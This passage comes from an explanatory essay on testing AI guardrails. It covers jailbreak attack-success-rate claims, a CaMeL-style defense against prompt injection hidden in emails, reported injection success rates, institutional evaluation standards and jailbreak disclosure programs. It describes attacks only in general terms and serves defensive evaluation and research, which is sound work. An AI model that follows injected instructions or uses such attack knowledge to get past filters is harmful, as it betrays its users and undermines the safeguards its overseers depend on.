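The company could run a better test. It freezes the main model, both filters and their thresholds, and chooses 200 harmful requests from four areas that it names. It then hires testers and gives them the design documents for both filters, but they see only what a customer sees. They may send 500 messages for each request, counting every turn and every restart, from up to ten accounts. Some testers run an automated search and others work by hand. Reviewers read the answers against a published checklist.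 The results might look like this:

| Messages allowed per request | Requests answered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| 500 | 34 of 200 | 17% |

The advertised 99% corresponds to the first row. Suppose the filters also blocked 80 of 20,000 harmless customer messages, or 0.4%. The company could then publish this claim:

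> An attacker will get useful answers to no more than 25% of harmful requests in the four listed areas. This assumes the attacker knows how both filters work, sees only replies, and sends at most 500 messages per request from at most ten accounts. The filters block no more than 0.5% of customers' harmless messages. Both figures apply to the model, filters and thresholds as of December 1, 2026.

The limit is 25% instead of 17% for two reasons. With only 200 requests, sampling error could put the true rate for these testers as high as 23%. The remaining margin allows for somewhat better attackers. Its size is a judgment that others can dispute by attacking the assistant.

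An outside team would refute the claim if it stayed within these limits and got answers to 40% of a large new set of requests from the same areas. Reaching 60% with access to the filters' scores would not refute it, because the limits exclude that access, but the company should still want to know about the result. The claim doesn't cover instructions hidden in web pages or emails, which need a separate test with a different attacker. It also stops applying when the company changes the model, a filter or a threshold.

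"No more than 25%" is much less attractive in an advertisement than "99% blocked", even though both describe the same guardrail. Companies are unlikely to publish claims like the first unless customers or regulators ask for them.

### Three obstacles to good tests

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why even careful researchers struggle to follow rules like these.

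An attack's success is hard to define when a model can write anything, because there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Many automated judges count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A user can also ask a model to repeat harmful text they supplied, which produces harmful output without revealing any meaningful weakness. Human reviewers help, but people without the right training can't easily tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

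The choice of judge can also bias the results toward a particular guardrail. If the same model serves as both output filter and judge, it blocks exactly the replies it would count as successful attacks. The measured attack success rate is then zero, even if harmful replies get through. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing a judge unrelated to the filter and publishing the judge's checklist.

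A second obstacle is that nobody can list or bound the inputs an attacker might try. The worked claim limits the number of messages and accounts but not what the messages say. Researchers could limit the text artificially, for example by letting attackers add only a short prefix to a request. Rando and colleagues favor such narrow problems for scientific work because they let researchers compare defenses and measure progress. They accept vaguer problems when a paper demonstrates a clear and immediate danger, and they want every paper to state which of the two purposes it serves. Readers of guardrail papers could then tell a result on a simplified problem from a claim about a product.

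The third obstacle is that companies update closed systems without announcing it, often to stop an attack that someone has just reported. If a second team can't reproduce an attack a month later, the first team may have been wrong or the company may have changed the system. Testers can record the date and model version, but only the company knows when it changed a filter. The company could keep an unchanged copy available to testers for a fixed period.

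Some researchers think this pessimism is overdone, because layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough even if nobody can analyze the safeguards. Rando and colleagues reply that complicated and secret systems also prevent rigorous testing. They add that newer models have improved mainly against average attacks and little against worst-case ones. Timings AISI published later in 2025 suggest more progress, although its experts still broke every system they tested.

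### What a small research group can afford

The test in the worked example could take 100,000 messages. That would cost $4,800 at the prices for Claude Fable 5.2 given earlier, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per message. Human attackers can cost more, as the prize money in the 2025 competition shows. A university group may also lose its accounts after sending so many harmful requests.

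Some of the rules take little effort to follow. Stating the threat model takes a paragraph, and anyone can run the search that Chen and colleagues released. Nasr and colleagues advise academics who propose a guardrail to spend some time trying to break it by hand, since its developers are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. They also warn against making resistance to the published automated attacks the goal, because a guardrail can withstand all of them and still fail.

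A group with a small budget can make a smaller claim, such as "no more than 10% within 50 messages, against two automated searches and one day of attacks by hand". This result is still useful, and a group with more money can extend it later.

### Defenses that restrict what an agent can do

The unlimited range of possible inputs matters less if a guardrail controls actions instead of trying to recognize malicious text. An agent has a limited set of tools, and ordinary code can check each use of them. CaMeL, which the 2025 re-test left out, works this way. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the mechanism.

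Suppose a user asks the example assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a plan: find the email, extract the address, send the report.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools and can't change the plan.
3. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
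4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. For example, the policy might require the user's approval before the assistant sends a report to an address found in outside text.

An instruction hidden in the email can make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan. Testers therefore don't need to measure how often that model falls for injections. They can assume that it always does and let the attacker choose its output. If $p$ is the plan, $q$ the second model's output, $C(p,q)$ the set of tool calls that result and $\Pi$ the set that the policy allows, the property to check is

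$$C(p,q) \subseteq \Pi \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Program code can enforce a policy on every output, whereas nobody can test a filter on every possible text. The tests have to find out whether the policy allows anything harmful, whether the tags are right, and whether information can leak in a way the interpreter doesn't check.

The policy is essential to this protection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, by Praneeth Narisetty and colleagues, cites CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, in which the agent completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within the threat model succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with the policy checks switched off, in which 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed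 far fewer ordinary tasks. Test results for this kind of guardrail are therefore hard to interpret without the policy and the share of tasks completed.

Testers should also count how often the agent asks its user for approval. Narisetty and colleagues point out that people get tired of frequent requests, and that an attacker can try to talk the user into approving a harmful action.

Other weaknesses lie outside the policy check. Xu and colleagues note that CaMeL assumes a trustworthy user and a correct policy, and that several permitted actions may be harmful in combination. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information through side channels, such as an error that the attacker triggers. They also excluded attacks whose only effect is misleading text, such as a false summary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines injections that pass from one agent to another, which a test of a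 single agent would miss. Because the design assumes a trustworthy user, it offers no protection against jailbreaks, so the example assistant would still need its filters.

Narisetty and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. The adaptive attack tried to mislead that model. On three AgentDojo applications, static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

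These results are encouraging but weak. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attack, so the adaptive attack's lower success rate suggests that it was poorly designed, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The small model they used never followed an injected instruction in one of the three applications, even without a guardrail, which lowered all the averages. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds such security tools. A stronger search, restricted to actions the rules already permit, would be more informative.

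### What institutions ask for

Several institutions have published guidance that developers could use for such tests. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI released *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which gives its authors' views, not the organization's. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step procedure for developers. NIST's taxonomy supplies a common vocabulary. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a jailbreak benchmark from a group of companies and universities.

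| Source | Attacker assumed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Various threat actors, with no single standard attacker | No |
| AISI | Whichever attackers the developer names | No |
| NIST | None; it classifies attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge | No |
| EU code | Its risk tiers describe the model's capabilities, not an attacker | Voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding duties |
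| MLCommons | Someone who uses a standard set of common jailbreak techniques | No |

The GovAI report's seven recommendations cover more than the attack test. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks, with false-positive rates, and describe in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do. They would assess each version of a service separately. A company that runs both filters on its chat page but only one for business customers, for example, has two attack success rates. Requirements would rise as models become more capable, and companies would reassess their safeguards after new findings. The last two recommendations would give vetted scientists fuller access under closer oversight. The report also notes that current evaluations mostly examine the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release, the safeguards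 most relevant to long searches and multiple accounts.

AISI comes closest to the rules above. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is enough. It recommends that the stated requirements include the threat actors and any assumptions, and that third parties gather or review some of the evidence. But it lists static tests as one type of evidence, so a developer could complete all five steps and still have tested only a weak attacker.

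MLCommons is the most specific about its attacker, but that attacker is weak. Its "Resilience Gap" is a model's ordinary safety score minus its score under a fixed suite of attacks, with the same automated judge for both. In the first release, the scores of 39 text models fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The gap should be reported with both scores, because a model that falls from 95 to 80 has a larger gap than one that falls from 60 to 55 but is safer both with and without the attacks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues describe, likewise covers only known or easily found attacks.

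Only the EU code is directly connected to binding law. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns the few companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps these companies meet mandatory duties. One of the code's measures, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53, which is itself a law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

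Companies' own policies describe attackers mostly by their scientific skill. In the versions that METR collected in December 2025, Anthropic distinguished people with basic technical training from state weapons programs, and OpenAI distinguished novices from experts. These categories help estimate how much harm an answer could do. But a novice in biology may have a jailbreak that an expert found and shared, so an evaluation also has to specify what the attacker knows about the guardrail and how many attempts they get.

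### Reporting a successful jailbreak

People can refute a public claim about a guardrail only if they can report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often can't. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete procedures for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a researcher had to apply to a program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks that the company had already fixed. Both companies graded reports by unpublished criteria.

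The best procedure for reporting jailbreaks was Anthropic's program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers could publish after agreeing on the timing with the company, and could warn other affected developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then named xAI) about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

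Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can inform governments and other affected companies;
- publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, drawing on standards such as *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous biological requests, and let independent experts hear appeals;
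- accept reports all year and for many types of harm;
- share data on jailbreaks and fixes with each other regularly.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one set of criteria, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also pay rewards, funded by the companies, and publish statistics on how often researchers find jailbreaks, how serious they are, and how long each developer takes to fix them. It would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process.

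The statistics would be especially useful for evaluation, because outsiders currently have little information about how quickly companies fix jailbreaks.

The comparison with software has limits, because a software patch usually removes a particular flaw, while a filter update may stop one form of a jailbreak and leave close variants working. Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong solution because these problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A waiting period before publication achieves much less for models with public weights, because downloaded copies stay unfixed. A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals would want to steal.

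Gleave has an interest in the outcome because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the proposal would also subject FAR.AI's findings to independent grading, and most of the immediate changes require little more than new contract terms and published criteria.
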